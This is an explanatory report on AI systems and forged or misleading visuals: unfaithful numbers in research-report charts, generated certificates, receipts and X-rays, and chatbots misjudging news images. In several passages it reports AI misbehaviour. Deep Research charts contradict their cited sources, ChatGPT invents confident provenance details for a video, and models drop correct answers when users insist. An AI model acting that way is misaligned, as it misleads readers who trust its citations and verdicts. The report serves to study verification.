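A chart can link to a working, relevant source and still contain numbers that the source does not support. In *Faithful Chart Generation for Multimodal Deep Research*, Yue, Guo and colleagues (2026) had several AI research systems write reports on 100 topics, then compared each number in the charts with the source the system had named. Among the charts by OpenAI's Deep Research that named a source, 99 percent named one that was accessible and relevant. Yet only 61 percent of the numbers matched the source, while 11 percent contradicted it and the auditors found no matching evidence for another 21 percent. These errors are the systems' own mistakes, not forgeries, but a reader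 who sees only the chart and its source line cannot tell the difference.

The audit compared value, measure, unit, subject and period, and accepted a number if it was within 10 percent of the source. This tolerance allows for small misreadings of a bar's height, but it would miss some forgeries. If a forger swapped the two sales figures, so that 52 came before 50, each number would be about 4 percent off and would pass, but the chart would show a fall instead of a rise. A checker should also compare the trend or difference shown in the chart with the source.

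Strict checking can leave a report with few charts. Yue and colleagues studied a system that decided what to draw before it looked for data. When they kept only the charts in which every value had support, the average number of charts per report fell from 6 to 1.45. They got better results with a system that changes the planned chart to fit the data it finds, and 83 percent of the numbers in its charts matched the named source.

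A chart can mislead by leaving out data, even if every number it shows matches the source table. If sales fell for nine years and rose in the tenth, a chart of the last two years shows only the rise. Extracting data from the chart cannot recover the missing years, and the models that Tonglet and colleagues tested answered only 10.5 percent of questions about such charts correctly. The checker has to look in the table for the years and categories that the chart omits.

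Some charts cannot be checked because the data are private or no longer online. A system can then attribute the figures to their publisher as an unconfirmed claim, but it should not state them as fact. A forger can also publish a matching table, perhaps in a spreadsheet or a fake annual report. The chart and table will then agree, so the checker has to establish whether the company really issued the document.

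## Forged certificates, medical scans and legal exhibits

A forged document persuades readers by resembling genuine ones they have seen. They expect a certificate, for example, to have a crest, a signature, a serial number and a familiar layout. Image generators used to garble lettering, which made their documents easy to spot. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which reviews material available up to 1 October 2026, lists several generators whose makers now advertise readable text in many languages, whole page layouts, and edits that change only one part of a page.

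Signs of handling also make a forgery more convincing. In *SynCred-Bench*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point to scan shadows, curved paper and the glare of a photographed screen. These details suggest that a real document exists, and they make a blurred letter look like a result of scanning or photography rather than forgery.

### Reading a document without checking it

A vision-language model that transcribes every word of a certificate correctly has found out which words are on the page. It has not found out whether the named institute put them there, because a forger would choose the same words. With F for a forgery, G for a genuine document and E for what the model observes, the probability of forgery after the observation is

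$$P(F \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid F)\,P(F)}{P(E \mid F)\,P(F) + P(E \mid G)\,P(G)}$$

Suppose 5 percent of the certificates an employer receives are forgeries. If genuine and forged certificates are equally likely to have the expected wording, reading it leaves the probability of forgery at 5 percent. If every genuine certificate has a seal and 95 percent of forgeries do too, seeing the seal lowers that probability only to 4.8 percent. A seal lowered it more when few forgers could reproduce one.

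### Damaged goods and receipts

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested pictures of the kind people submit in small civil disputes, such as a cracked phone, spoiled food, a dented car or a receipt. They collected 200 genuine pictures, 20 in each of ten categories, and had GPT-4o describe each one in detail, including flaws such as poor lighting. Six image generators then each made one picture from every description, for a total of 1,200 synthetic pictures. The researchers did not select the best ones.

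Each of 136 adults without forensic training judged ten genuine and ten synthetic pictures, knowing that some might be AI-generated. Four vision-language models judged all 1,400 pictures. The table leaves out the few "unsure" answers.

| | Genuine pictures accepted | Synthetic pictures detected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| people | 64.2% | 65.4% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 57.8% | 78.9% |
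| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 53.8% | 76.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 100% | 32.4% | 66.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 100% | 32.2% | 66.1% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the other two columns. It gives a fairer comparison than plain accuracy, the share of all answers that were correct, because six sevenths of the pictures the models judged were synthetic, compared with half of those each person judged. GPT-5.1's plain accuracy was 41.9 percent, compared with 64.8 percent for people, but its balanced accuracy was slightly higher than theirs.

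The models almost always needed strong evidence before they called a picture synthetic. In this test, they never called any of the 200 genuine pictures synthetic, though a model with a true error rate of 1 percent would also make no errors on that many pictures about 13 percent of the time. A verdict of "real" was much weaker evidence. The models detected an average of 5.9 percent of the pictures from Gemini 3 Pro Image, the hardest generator to detect, while people detected 48.5 percent. For Qwen-Image-Plus, the easiest, the figures were 97.6 and 93.0 percent.

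People were more suspicious of receipts than of any other category. They rejected 51.3 percent of the genuine receipts and accepted 29.1 percent of the synthetic ones. Their reasons for rejecting genuine receipts included creases, warped paper and uneven alignment, which are normal in a crumpled receipt. Telling people to look harder for flaws could therefore make them reject even more genuine receipts.

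The models' explanations were often too general to check. When GPT-5.1 judged a picture to be real, 96 percent of its reasons were stock phrases about natural textures or the absence of AI artifacts. Human participants sometimes considered whether the scene made sense. One rejected a picture of burnt toast served with fresh tomatoes, reasoning that nobody would put the two on one plate. All four models classified it as real, with a confidence of 6 or 7 out of 7.

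Asking several models helps less than it would if their errors were independent. All four models missed the same 38.8 percent of the synthetic pictures, whereas Tan and colleagues calculate that four independent models of average skill would all miss about 10 percent. Much of that gap arises because some generators' pictures are hard for every model to detect. Even if the models' errors were independent within each generator's pictures, their published detection rates imply that all four would miss about 29 percent. Combining people and models works somewhat better, because they tend to fail on different pictures, but both groups were wrong on 15.2 percent of pictures.

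Tan and colleagues also tested three detectors of AI-generated images, all based on methods published between 2020 and 2023. The detectors caught 0, 1.2 and 9.2 percent of the synthetic pictures.

### X-rays that nobody took

Mickael Tordjman of the Icahn School of Medicine in New York and colleagues tested 17 radiologists from six countries on 264 X-ray images, half of them genuine. According to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the radiological society that published the study, the radiologists first rated the technical quality of genuine and ChatGPT-generated X-rays without knowing the study's purpose. When the researchers then asked whether anything was unusual, seven of the 17 (41 percent) noticed that some images were AI-generated.

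Once the radiologists knew that the set contained synthetic images, they distinguished them from real ones with a mean accuracy of 75 percent, compared with about 50 percent for guessing. Individual radiologists scored between 58 and 92 percent, and years of experience made no difference. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) scored between 57 and 85 percent on the same images. GPT-4o did not detect all the fakes, though it had generated them. On a separate set of chest X-rays, half of them from a specialized generator called RoentGen, the radiologists scored 62 to 78 percent and the models 52 to 89 percent.

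JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine, reports that radiologists' diagnoses were about 92 percent accurate for both genuine and generated X-rays. A radiologist can correctly identify a fracture in a picture of a bone that never existed. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* similarly distinguishes between a model misreading a real scan and receiving a synthetic one. Better diagnostic skill reduces misreadings but not errors caused by synthetic scans.

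Newer generators can also work from a real scan. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*, mixed 320 genuine X-rays of diseased chests with 1,280 synthetic ones and asked four radiologists to judge whether each image was AI-generated, without telling them how many were. The radiologists correctly identified 92.4 percent of the genuine X-rays and 45.0 percent of the synthetic ones. They detected 56.1 percent of the images generated from text alone, but only 34.0 percent of those based on a healthy person's X-ray, which probably kept more of the texture and anatomy of a real scan.

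Balanced accuracy in this experiment was 68.7 percent, lower than the 75 percent in Tordjman's. The two experiments used different radiologists and images, so the gap does not measure how much the generators had improved.

### Certificates, receipts and identity cards

Yang and colleagues made 600 pictures with GPT Image 2, including certificates, invoices, official notices, exam papers and charts, and collected 450 real pictures of similar kinds. They asked 15 vision-language models whether each picture was AI-generated. On average, the models detected 31.2 percent of the generated pictures and wrongly flagged 17.1 percent of the real ones. The table shows results for some of the models, the best commercial detection service, and a vote by five students on each picture in a sample of 200.

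| | Generated certificates, receipts and similar records detected | All generated pictures detected | Real pictures wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 69.5% | 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89% | 55.3% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 11.5% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9% | 12.7% | 0.4% |
| Llama 3.2 11B Vision | 94% | 86.3% | 79.6% |
| Hive AI (detection service) | 78% | 75.2% | 0.9% |
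| vote among five students | not reported | 63.0% | 27.0% |

Llama's high detection rate is weak evidence that it can spot forgeries, because it labeled nearly everything AI-generated. The other models' results vary too much to support the general conclusion that vision-language models cannot spot forged certificates. However, all the pictures came from one generator, and the two Claude models may do worse on pictures from other generators.

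When models accepted a generated picture, 66.1 percent of their explanations mentioned its orderly layout or template. One model accepted a notice about a postponed exam because of its consistent typography, layout and paper texture. A forger would ask the generator for exactly these features. (A model's explanation is not necessarily how it reached its verdict.)

Other tests gave mixed results:

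- ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn* describes a test with more than 3,000 receipts and forms in which GPT-Image-2 had replaced details such as totals and dates. People identified the fakes 50.1 percent of the time, and the model that had made them called them genuine in nearly 85 percent of cases.
- Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GPT4o-Receipt*, compared 30 people with five models on 1,235 receipts. The people were better at seeing visual flaws but worse at deciding which receipts were fake.
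- *TextFake* (2026) told three models to inspect the lettering, visual flaws and layout of pictures that contain text. On pictures with Marathi text, GPT-5.4 was right 85.1 percent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 89.4 percent and Gemini 3 Pro 100 percent. GPT-5.4 did far worse in the test by Yang and colleagues, so the instructions may matter a great deal, but the pictures also differed.

*From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (2026) reports that even the strongest public detectors missed more than 25 percent of synthetic identity cards of a kind they had not seen before. Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, found that publicly available generators imitated the surface appearance of identity documents but not their structural and forensic features, and concluded that the risk may be overestimated. The two results are compatible because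 a forgery that would fail a forensic examination can still pass a check based only on a small photograph, which is usually all a chatbot has.

In all these tests, the model receives the picture directly and must classify it as genuine or fake. The tests do not measure how often search engines index forged certificates, or whether a chatbot would cite one when a user asks about someone's qualifications. The experiment with the repainted pub suggests that a retrieved picture can determine a model's answer, but it used ordinary photographs rather than documents.

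### Documented forgeries and press tests

In their review, Wu and colleagues cite April 2026 reports by two Chinese news outlets, Jiemian News and ThePaper, on a false poster announcing an executive's appointment and a forged statement that a company had been dissolved. As a test, journalists at both outlets also used an image generator to replace portraits, names and dates on pictures of identity documents. The generator made the edits, but nobody used the results to open a bank account. The poster and statement are also weak evidence of fraud, because Wu and colleagues do not mention a victim or a loss, and in one passage they list notices among the outlets' tests.

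Tan and colleagues mention clearer cases outside corporate notices. Customers reportedly sent AI-altered pictures of rotten or damaged goods to get refunds, and a California court rejected an AI-generated video of a supposed witness and imposed sanctions.

Commercial figures do not show how common such fraud is. The identity-verification company Entrust reported that digital forgeries made up 57.46 percent of the document fraud it detected between September 2023 and August 2024. Wu and colleagues point out that the figure covers only one company's customers and does not separate AI-generated documents from other digital forgeries, such as those made with ordinary editing software. Because it is a share of detected fraud, it could also rise if physical forgeries became rarer or Entrust got better at finding digital ones. The reporting period ended before the generators used in most of the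 tests above were released.

Experienced reviewers may underestimate the problem for a similar reason, since they would not know if they had approved a convincing fake. One practitioner told ICAEW, the accountants' institute for England and Wales, "I've yet to see an AI‑generated receipt that would genuinely fool me".

### Checking one certificate in three ways

Suppose a job applicant sends a picture of a crane operator's certificate. It names a training institute and has the number 254817-3, an issue date of 14 March 2025 and an expiry date of 14 March 2028. The applicant never took the course and made the picture with an image generator.

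At the rates in the table above, the best detection service would have a 78 percent chance of flagging the picture by inspecting its pixels. If one certificate in a hundred is a generated forgery, then among 10,000 certificates the service would flag 78 of the 100 forgeries and miss 22. It would also flag about 89 genuine certificates, so fewer than half of its flags would be correct.

Programs that detect AI-generated images do worse on documents than on ordinary photographs. *Beyond Natural Images* (Fu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on synthetic versions of both, made with the same generators. On average, the detectors rated a synthetic picture as more likely to be fake than a real one 77 percent of the time for ordinary photographs and 70 percent for photographed documents. The traces of generation were clearer where the text was dense, so a detector that examines only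 the middle of a mostly blank certificate could miss them. Programs that look for edited regions also do worse on AI edits than on earlier kinds of forgery. TruFor scored 0.751 on *AIForge-Doc* (2026), a set of 4,061 AI-edited receipts and forms, compared with 0.96 on earlier forgeries, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

*Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026) describes a newer detector that correctly classified 95.77 percent of the pictures in a test with GPT-Image-2. But even a perfect detector would only reveal whether AI had made or changed the picture. It would find no AI traces in a certificate the applicant had typed in a word processor.

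**Checking internal consistency.** The dates fit if the institute's certificates are valid for three years. The last digit of the number may be a check digit, which the issuer calculates from the others. Suppose the institute multiplies the first digit by 1, the second by 2 and so on, adds the results, and keeps the last digit of the sum:

$$1\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 5 + 3\cdot 4 + 4\cdot 8 + 5\cdot 1 + 6\cdot 7 = 103 \;\rightarrow\; 3$$

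The number passes, but a forger who made up all seven digits would also pass one time in ten, and one who copied the number from a real certificate would pass every time.

A program can apply such rules with little computation, and *Generation of Programmatic Rules for Document Forgery Detection Using Large Language Models* (2025) describes language models that write the rules as code. The rules work only if the document is transcribed accurately. *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2026) found that models reading receipts sometimes added up the items themselves when the printed total was missing. A check that compares the total with the items would then pass, because the model had calculated the total from those items.

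In *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?*, Ren, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested three reviewers who had done this work. The researchers replaced the name, address and identifying numbers in genuine bank statements, pay stubs and tax forms, but left the amounts alone. The reviewers, who did not know about the changes, identified a real sign of forgery in only 14 of 132 judgments (10.6 percent). In all 14, the sign was mismatched numbers, such as two versions of the same account number, rather than the look of an edited field.

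The reviewers found 9 of the 23 cases in which numbers disagreed within one file, but only 5 of the 78 in which they disagreed between files. Software that compares every file would probably find more. The reviewers found no sign of forgery in the 31 files where the researchers' own checks found no conflict. The study had only three reviewers and no genuine files for comparison, and the researchers work for a company that sells fraud detection. Ren and colleagues note that matching numbers do not prove that a bank issued the documents.

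**Asking the issuer or a registry.** The employer looks up certificate number 254817-3 in the institute's register and finds that it belongs to someone else, who took a course in first aid. This exposes the forgery however well the applicant made it. The employer has to compare the name, course and dates, because finding the number only confirms that it exists. As with a chart's source, the employer should find the register independently rather than follow a web address or QR code on the certificate.

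Suppose again that 5 percent of certificates are forgeries, and that the register confirms 98 percent of genuine ones and 1 percent of forgeries. The probability that a confirmed certificate is a forgery is then

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.05}{0.01 \times 0.05 + 0.98 \times 0.95} \approx 0.0005$$

or about one in 1,900. A failed lookup is less conclusive. About 28 percent of the certificates without a match would be genuine, perhaps because of a changed surname or a missing entry, so the employer should call the institute before rejecting the applicant.

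The table compares the checks on this certificate and four variations.

| Document | Pixels | Consistency | Issuer's register |
|---|---|---|---|
| generated, with an invented number | may show traces | fails nine times in ten | no such number |
| generated, with a copied number | may show traces | passes | different name or course |
| typed by hand, with a copied number | no AI traces | passes | different name or course |
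| genuine, but since withdrawn | no AI traces | passes | withdrawn |
| genuine, but sent by someone else | no AI traces | passes | confirmed |

In the last case the employer also has to check the applicant's identity.

The hospital's image archive serves as the register for an X-ray and can link the scan to a patient and the machine that took it. The bixonimania photograph had no patient record. A receipt can be compared with the shop's sales records, or with the buyer's bank statement if the bank supplies it. A photograph of a dented car has no issuer, so an insurer would have to inspect the car or ask the repair shop.

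Issuers sometimes close, keep their records private, or answer too slowly for a chatbot that must reply in seconds. The chatbot can then attribute the claim to the certificate, as it would with a chart it cannot check. "The certificate names this person as a qualified crane operator, but I have not confirmed it with the institute" is accurate whether the certificate is genuine or forged.

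## Generated and staged news scenes in chatbot answers

A news photograph usually has no issuer who can confirm that it is authentic, and people tend to ask chatbots about it in the first hours, before anyone has investigated it. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, has been testing chatbots on such questions and published results from the first five months on 28 August 2026. Chatbots misidentified generated scenes as real and matched real footage to the wrong events.

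### Full Fact's trial

From February 2026, Full Fact's reporters wrote neutral questions that a reader might ask about the claims they were checking. They put these questions to Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, ChatGPT 5 and xAI's Grok 4 just before publishing their article on each claim, and again afterward.

On 10 July, a passenger on a Ryanair flight from Greece to Germany nearly went out through a broken window. An AI-generated picture of the cabin spread on social media, and ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini 2.5 Pro misidentified it as real. Full Fact's *Fake image of Ryanair plane after passenger was nearly sucked out* lists the differences between the fake and genuine photographs of the damage. The fake shows the whole window frame destroyed and broken glass on the seats, although the real window was reportedly acrylic. The footwell and oxygen masks also look different. The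 fake carries a hidden watermark from the tools of OpenAI, which develops ChatGPT.

Full Fact listed 39 major errors, 33 from before its articles appeared and 6 from after. One entry can cover several models, and the 33 earlier entries contain 60 wrong answers: 23 from Grok, 11 from Gemini 2.5 Flash, 10 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 9 from ChatGPT and 7 from Gemini 3.1 Pro. At least 27 of those 33 entries concern a picture or video.

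| Picture or video | Entries | Example of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| generated or edited, called real | 14 | a generated picture of burning ambulances shows an arson attack in London |
| real, assigned to the wrong event | 10 | a religious procession in Poland is a protest in Southampton |
| acted or from a video game, called real | 2 | a scene from an Egyptian television series shows an Israeli soldier |
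| real, called AI-generated | 1 | footage of a 2020 market fire in the United Arab Emirates is AI-generated |

Full Fact does not report how many questions it asked or how many answers were correct, so the trial's error rate is unknown. Sixty wrong answers would be 12 percent of the total if it put 100 claims to all five models, but 4 percent if it put 300 claims to them. Grok's high count is also hard to compare with the others because it is unclear whether every model received every question.

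The claims were not a random sample either. Reporters chose them because they looked worth checking, and most were false, so the trial could hardly show how often chatbots reject genuine pictures. (Google's own AI detector apparently did so, according to Full Fact (2026), when it flagged five images whose posters, all politicians, denied using AI.)

According to Full Fact's *What's the harm?* (2026), published in October, AI-generated falsehoods make up nearly a quarter of everything the charity checks. Generated or edited pictures account for 14 of the 33 earlier entries (42 percent). This suggests that such pictures are harder for models than other false claims, but the two figures may cover different periods, and some of the 14 pictures may not be AI-generated.

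### The companies' objections and the second round

OpenAI and Google objected that Full Fact had used the models through developer APIs instead of the products most people use. Google added that the Gemini models were out of date. OpenAI also pointed out that the questions contained links to social media posts, not the image or video files.

The objection about links is important because a model that couldn't open a link would have had to guess. This might explain two odd answers about a generated picture of a political rally in Wigan, which Gemini 3.1 Pro identified as "the back of a bus" and ChatGPT as a car boot sale. People do paste links into chatbots, so the question was fair, but a wrong answer is weak evidence that the model misjudged the image.

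Google said that when it entered the same claims on the Gemini website, Gemini consistently debunked them. But Google ran this retest after Full Fact had contacted it, when Full Fact's articles would have been available to search. The retest is therefore weak evidence of what a user would have learned on the day a picture appeared.

In Full Fact's second round, every model that had been wrong about the Ryanair picture gave the right answer, as did the models that had mistaken a Green Party campaign video in Bengali for an election celebration. Grok and one Gemini model cited Full Fact's articles when they rejected the ambulance picture.

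Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro still accepted as real a generated image of Earth supposedly taken on the Artemis II moon mission. Gemini 3.1 Pro still called the genuine market fire AI-generated and misdated footage of a September 2025 march to May 2026. Grok still accepted a generated protest video and a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant. It also withdrew a false quotation from Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, but then denied that he was the mayor.

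A model that cites a fact check has found an article about the picture, but this does not make it better at judging pictures, and it would presumably make the same mistake with the next one.

Full Fact has since started a regular benchmark, but it does not retest the pictures. For the first report, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, Full Fact staff asked 22 questions about facts and civic topics, such as voter identification, every day for ten weeks. The closest later evidence is a single case from September 2026. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026) describes an altered photograph from Donald Trump's White House dinner for Xi Jinping. Grok repeatedly called it authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Copilot answered that it had insufficient evidence.

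### Chatbots and their makers' own pictures

A chatbot can give a wrong answer simply by misjudging an image. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025), in *AI's blind spot*, reported two such cases for the news agency AFP in November 2025. In one, a picture seemed to show Elizaldy Co, a former Philippine lawmaker facing corruption charges, in Portugal. People searching for him asked AI Mode, the chatbot in Google's search engine, about the picture, and it answered that the picture was authentic. A web developer had made it "for fun" with Nano Banana, Google's image generator. He later labeled his post as AI-generated, but the picture drew more than a million views.

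The other picture showed men with flags and torches at a protest in Pakistan-administered Kashmir. Someone had made it with Gemini, but both Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot identified it as a real photograph of the protest.

A chatbot can make these mistakes because it has no record of the pictures that its developer's image generator has made for other people. It can recognize one only from visible flaws, or from a hidden mark if it has a tool that reads the mark.

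A test by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, suggests that chatbots commonly failed to recognize AI-generated videos at the start of 2026. Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) asked three chatbots about videos made with OpenAI's generator Sora, after removing the visible watermark. Grok failed to identify them as AI-generated 95 percent of the time, ChatGPT 92.5 percent and Gemini 78 percent. The Decoder reports that the test used 20 videos. Since 92.5 percent of 20 is not a whole number, each chatbot must have answered more than once per video. The percentages apply only to the versions tested, and newer models may do better.

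Chatbots also have trouble with genuine photographs. In 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University asked seven chatbots to confirm that ten pictures by news photographers were real and to name each picture's place, date and source, according to Columbia Journalism Review. Eugenio and colleagues report that all seven failed to identify the pictures' provenance correctly, which could mean that each got anywhere from one to all ten wrong.

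### When the caption comes from the search results

In other cases, the false information comes from text that a search finds along with the picture. Full Fact's *Google Lens's AI overviews shared misleading information about images* (13 August 2025) describes a test of the summaries Google shows above its image search results. Full Fact searched for stills from misleading videos it had already checked. For at least ten videos, the summaries failed to identify the footage as fake or made other false claims about it. In four cases, they repeated the claim that had circulated on social media.

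All four images were miscaptioned. A crowd on a beach that appears to be in Goa, India, was described as asylum seekers at Dover. An airliner leaving Heathrow in May 2024 was described as the Air India plane that crashed in June 2025. A mosque fire in Indonesia was said to be in Barcelona, and a crowd with Palestinian flags, filmed in December 2023, was said to be at the funeral of Pope Francis in April 2025.

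Google blamed the search results rather than the model that wrote the summaries. It said the search had found pages that paired the matching picture with false text, and that the summaries drew on that text. This explanation is plausible for the four repeated captions, and it means that a model could describe the beach accurately and still wrongly identify its location as Dover.

Copied captions are especially misleading because they can look like confirmation from several sources. Suppose that a caption is as likely to be true as false, and that a page is four times as likely to print it if it is true. If n pages have each checked the caption independently, the odds in its favor are

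$$\frac{P(\text{true} \mid n \text{ pages})}{P(\text{false} \mid n \text{ pages})} = 4^n$$

With five such pages, the odds are 1,024 to 1 if the pages are independent. If four of them copied the caption from the fifth, there is only one piece of evidence, and the odds are 4 to 1. A program that counts pages treats the two cases alike. This mistake is easy to make with reverse image search, which looks for copies of a picture, because people who repost a picture often copy its caption too.

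An older copy of the picture is better evidence of its date than any number of later repetitions. If one page really published the flag footage in 2023, the footage can't show a funeral in 2025, however many later pages give it that caption. The older page may not rank high in the results, so a checker has to look for the earliest copy. That copy can rule out the false date even if its own caption gives the wrong place.

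Google's explanation does not cover all of the errors. *Arma 3*, a military simulation game, is a common source of fake war footage. Full Fact ran searches on two stills taken moments apart from one *Arma 3* clip. The summary for the first still described a gun that shoots down incoming rockets, and the summary for the second described a SpaceX rocket launch. Neither repeated the false caption from social media, which was about a Chinese plane. The system more likely matched each still to real pictures that looked similar.

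A wrong match can come with convincing details. In the 2026 trial, Full Fact asked ChatGPT about a video of a fire in Glasgow that people had shared as an Iranian missile attack on Tel Aviv. ChatGPT replied that the video "matches footage first posted by Israeli outlet N12", and gave an October 2024 date and a street in Tel Aviv. It may have found a report on a different fire or made up the details. Either way, a reader would probably take the details as signs of careful checking.

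The published answers rarely show which kind of mistake occurred. Asking the same question with search on and off would help tell them apart, as with the invented eye disease.

### What a picture adds to a false claim

Earlier psychological studies found that people rate claims as more credible when a picture accompanies them. In *Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models*, Plebe, Douglas and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar effect in four models. They collected 500 news items that the fact-checking site PolitiFact had rated, half of them true and half false, and showed the models each item with and without its picture. The models rated how likely a social media user was to share each item on a scale from 1 to 5.

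Adding the picture raised the sharing rate by a relative 14.5 percent for false news and 5.3 percent for true news. For example, a model that shared 40 of 100 false items as text alone would share about 46 with pictures. A blank image made no significant difference, so the effect came from what the pictures showed.

| Model | Effect of pictures on sharing |
|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL | false news up 21.2% |
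| GPT-4o-mini | false news up 20.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | weaker effect, but still larger for false news |
| Claude 3 Haiku | weaker effect, with no significant difference between true and false news |

All four models date from 2024 or earlier, and the experiment relied on role-play. The models often refused when Plebe and colleagues asked them directly whether they would share controversial items, so the researchers described a user and asked what that user would do. Most of these users had an assigned personality or background, and some were narcissistic or psychopathic. A model could give these answers because it has learned that people like to share pictures, without rating the news as any more credible. The results are better evidence about simulated users, or automated accounts with a persona, than about whether a chatbot treats a false claim as true.

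Pictures can also make models worse at judging claims. *Is a Picture Worth a Thousand Words?* (2026) compared models' verdicts from text evidence alone with their verdicts from the same text plus a picture. Accuracy fell slightly for all four models tested even when human fact-checkers had selected the picture, for example from 64.2 to 63.5 percent for GPT-4o. It fell further when a search had selected the picture, with Llama 3.2 dropping from 49.6 to 41.2 percent.

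For 112 of the validation claims, the picture changed whether GPT-4o's verdict was correct. It corrected 51 verdicts and made 61 wrong. Two annotators judged that only 32 of the 112 pictures contained information needed to check the claim. Many of the rest repeated the text or were irrelevant, such as a portrait of someone the claim mentioned. The researchers therefore had one model decide whether the picture was needed and a second model use that advice to give the verdict, which improved accuracy.

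Text can also lead a model to contradict a picture. In *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (January 2026), Zhang, Ding and colleagues started with 920 multiple-choice questions about photographs that all eleven of their models answered correctly. They then sent each model a message arguing for a wrong answer, for instance that a bird plainly in flight was sitting. After one message, average accuracy fell from 100 to 51.7 percent.

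Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 84.6 percent of its correct answers and GPT-4o-mini only 16.3 percent. Accuracy also depended on the kind of message. GPT-4o usually resisted arguments, but it was right only 26.4 percent of the time after a message that simply insisted on the wrong answer. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right 59.3 percent of the time after such insistence, but only 10.5 percent after a seemingly logical argument.

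Extended reasoning might have helped the models, but Zhang and colleagues turned it off. The false text also came from the user, and chatbots may be too ready to agree with users, so a caption on a web page might have less influence.

Plebe and colleagues tested pictures that accompanied a claim, while Zhang and colleagues tested text that contradicted the picture, so their results do not conflict. Both effects can apply to a miscaptioned image. The photograph makes the claim more attractive to share, and the caption may lead a model to overlook a detail that doesn't fit, such as palm trees at Dover. In the laboratory attacks on retrieval, by contrast, an edited photograph led models to change answers they had given correctly without a picture.

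### An agent that investigates the scene

*EviScene* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) describes an agent that checks whether the situation in a picture is real, rather than whether AI made the picture. The agent classifies a generated illustration of an event that happened as supported, and a picture that gives a real event the wrong date as refuted.

The agent receives a picture without a caption and a general instruction to verify it. At each step, it notes what the last result established and what is still unresolved, then uses one tool. It can enlarge part of the picture, read text in the picture, search the web, search for similar pictures, open web pages, and compare the original with a picture it has found. After at most 24 steps, it gives a verdict and cites the results it relied on.

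Suppose the picture shows the opening of a museum. The agent might read the name on the building, search for it, and find a page saying the museum is still under construction. It would then check the page's date, because the museum may have opened since. The agent is instructed not to treat a search without results as proof that a picture is false, or a similar-looking picture as proof that it is true.

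The test set has 1,527 pictures, 377 supported and 1,150 refuted. Wang and colleagues blocked fact-checking sites during the investigation, so the agent could not look up a published verdict there. In the table, "sufficient evidence" is the share of all pictures for which a model gave the right verdict and adequate reasons for it.

| Model | Balanced accuracy, picture only | Balanced accuracy, with tools | Sufficient evidence, picture only | Sufficient evidence, with tools |
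|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 78.1% | 3.7% | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 75.6% | 81.6% | 9.1% | 42.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.6% | 62.4% | 5.6% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 68.7% | 71.7% | 6.7% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.7% | 72.3% | 1.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained for the task | not tested | 79.1% | not tested | 52.3% |

The tools improved the reasons for verdicts far more than the verdicts themselves. From the picture alone, GPT-5.5 was often right but could almost never establish why. With all the tools, the trained model had sufficient evidence for 52.3 percent of its verdicts. That share fell to 35.9 percent without web search, 40.0 percent without image search, and 46.0 percent when the model could not open pages or compare pictures.

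The trained model still accepted 253 refuted pictures and rejected 75 supported ones. It had sufficient evidence for only 798 of its 1,199 correct verdicts. If only one picture in ten were false, more than two-thirds of its "refuted" verdicts would be false alarms.

Wang and colleagues generated most of the refuted test pictures for the purpose. On the 289 pictures from the web, the trained agent's balanced accuracy was 77.2 percent, compared with 74.5 percent for the same model without training or tools. With so few pictures, that difference could be due to chance. Gemini 3.7 Flash graded all the answers, although it was also one of the models tested and had helped select examples for the second stage of the agent's training.

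### Comparing picture, caption and evidence

*Evidence Triangulation for Multimodal Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Papadopoulos, Chrysidis and colleagues, June 2026) deals specifically with miscaptioned images. Its dataset contains 5,704 posts from the social network X, about half of them misleading, and excludes manipulated and AI-generated pictures. The labels come from Community Notes, short corrections that X users write and rate.

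A vision-language model first rewrites each post as a clear claim and turns it into search queries. The system then searches the web with both the queries and the picture, removes results from social media and sites with a poor record for accuracy, and extracts the relevant passages. One passage disproved a post claiming that a photograph showed a Muslim congresswoman at an al-Qaeda camp. The photograph dates from 1978, and the woman the post seemed to mean was born in 1982.

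A small program called TRENT gives the verdict. It compares the picture with the evidence, the post's text with the evidence, and the text with the picture. For two vectors a and b from one of these comparisons, it passes on

$$R(a, b) = [\,a;\; b;\; |a - b|;\; a \odot b\,]$$

where the semicolons join the parts into one long vector and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. If a is (1, 0.5) and b is (0.8, −0.5), the differences are (0.2, 1) and the products (0.8, −0.25). The vectors agree in the first position and conflict in the second, and the program learns which conflicts indicate a false caption.

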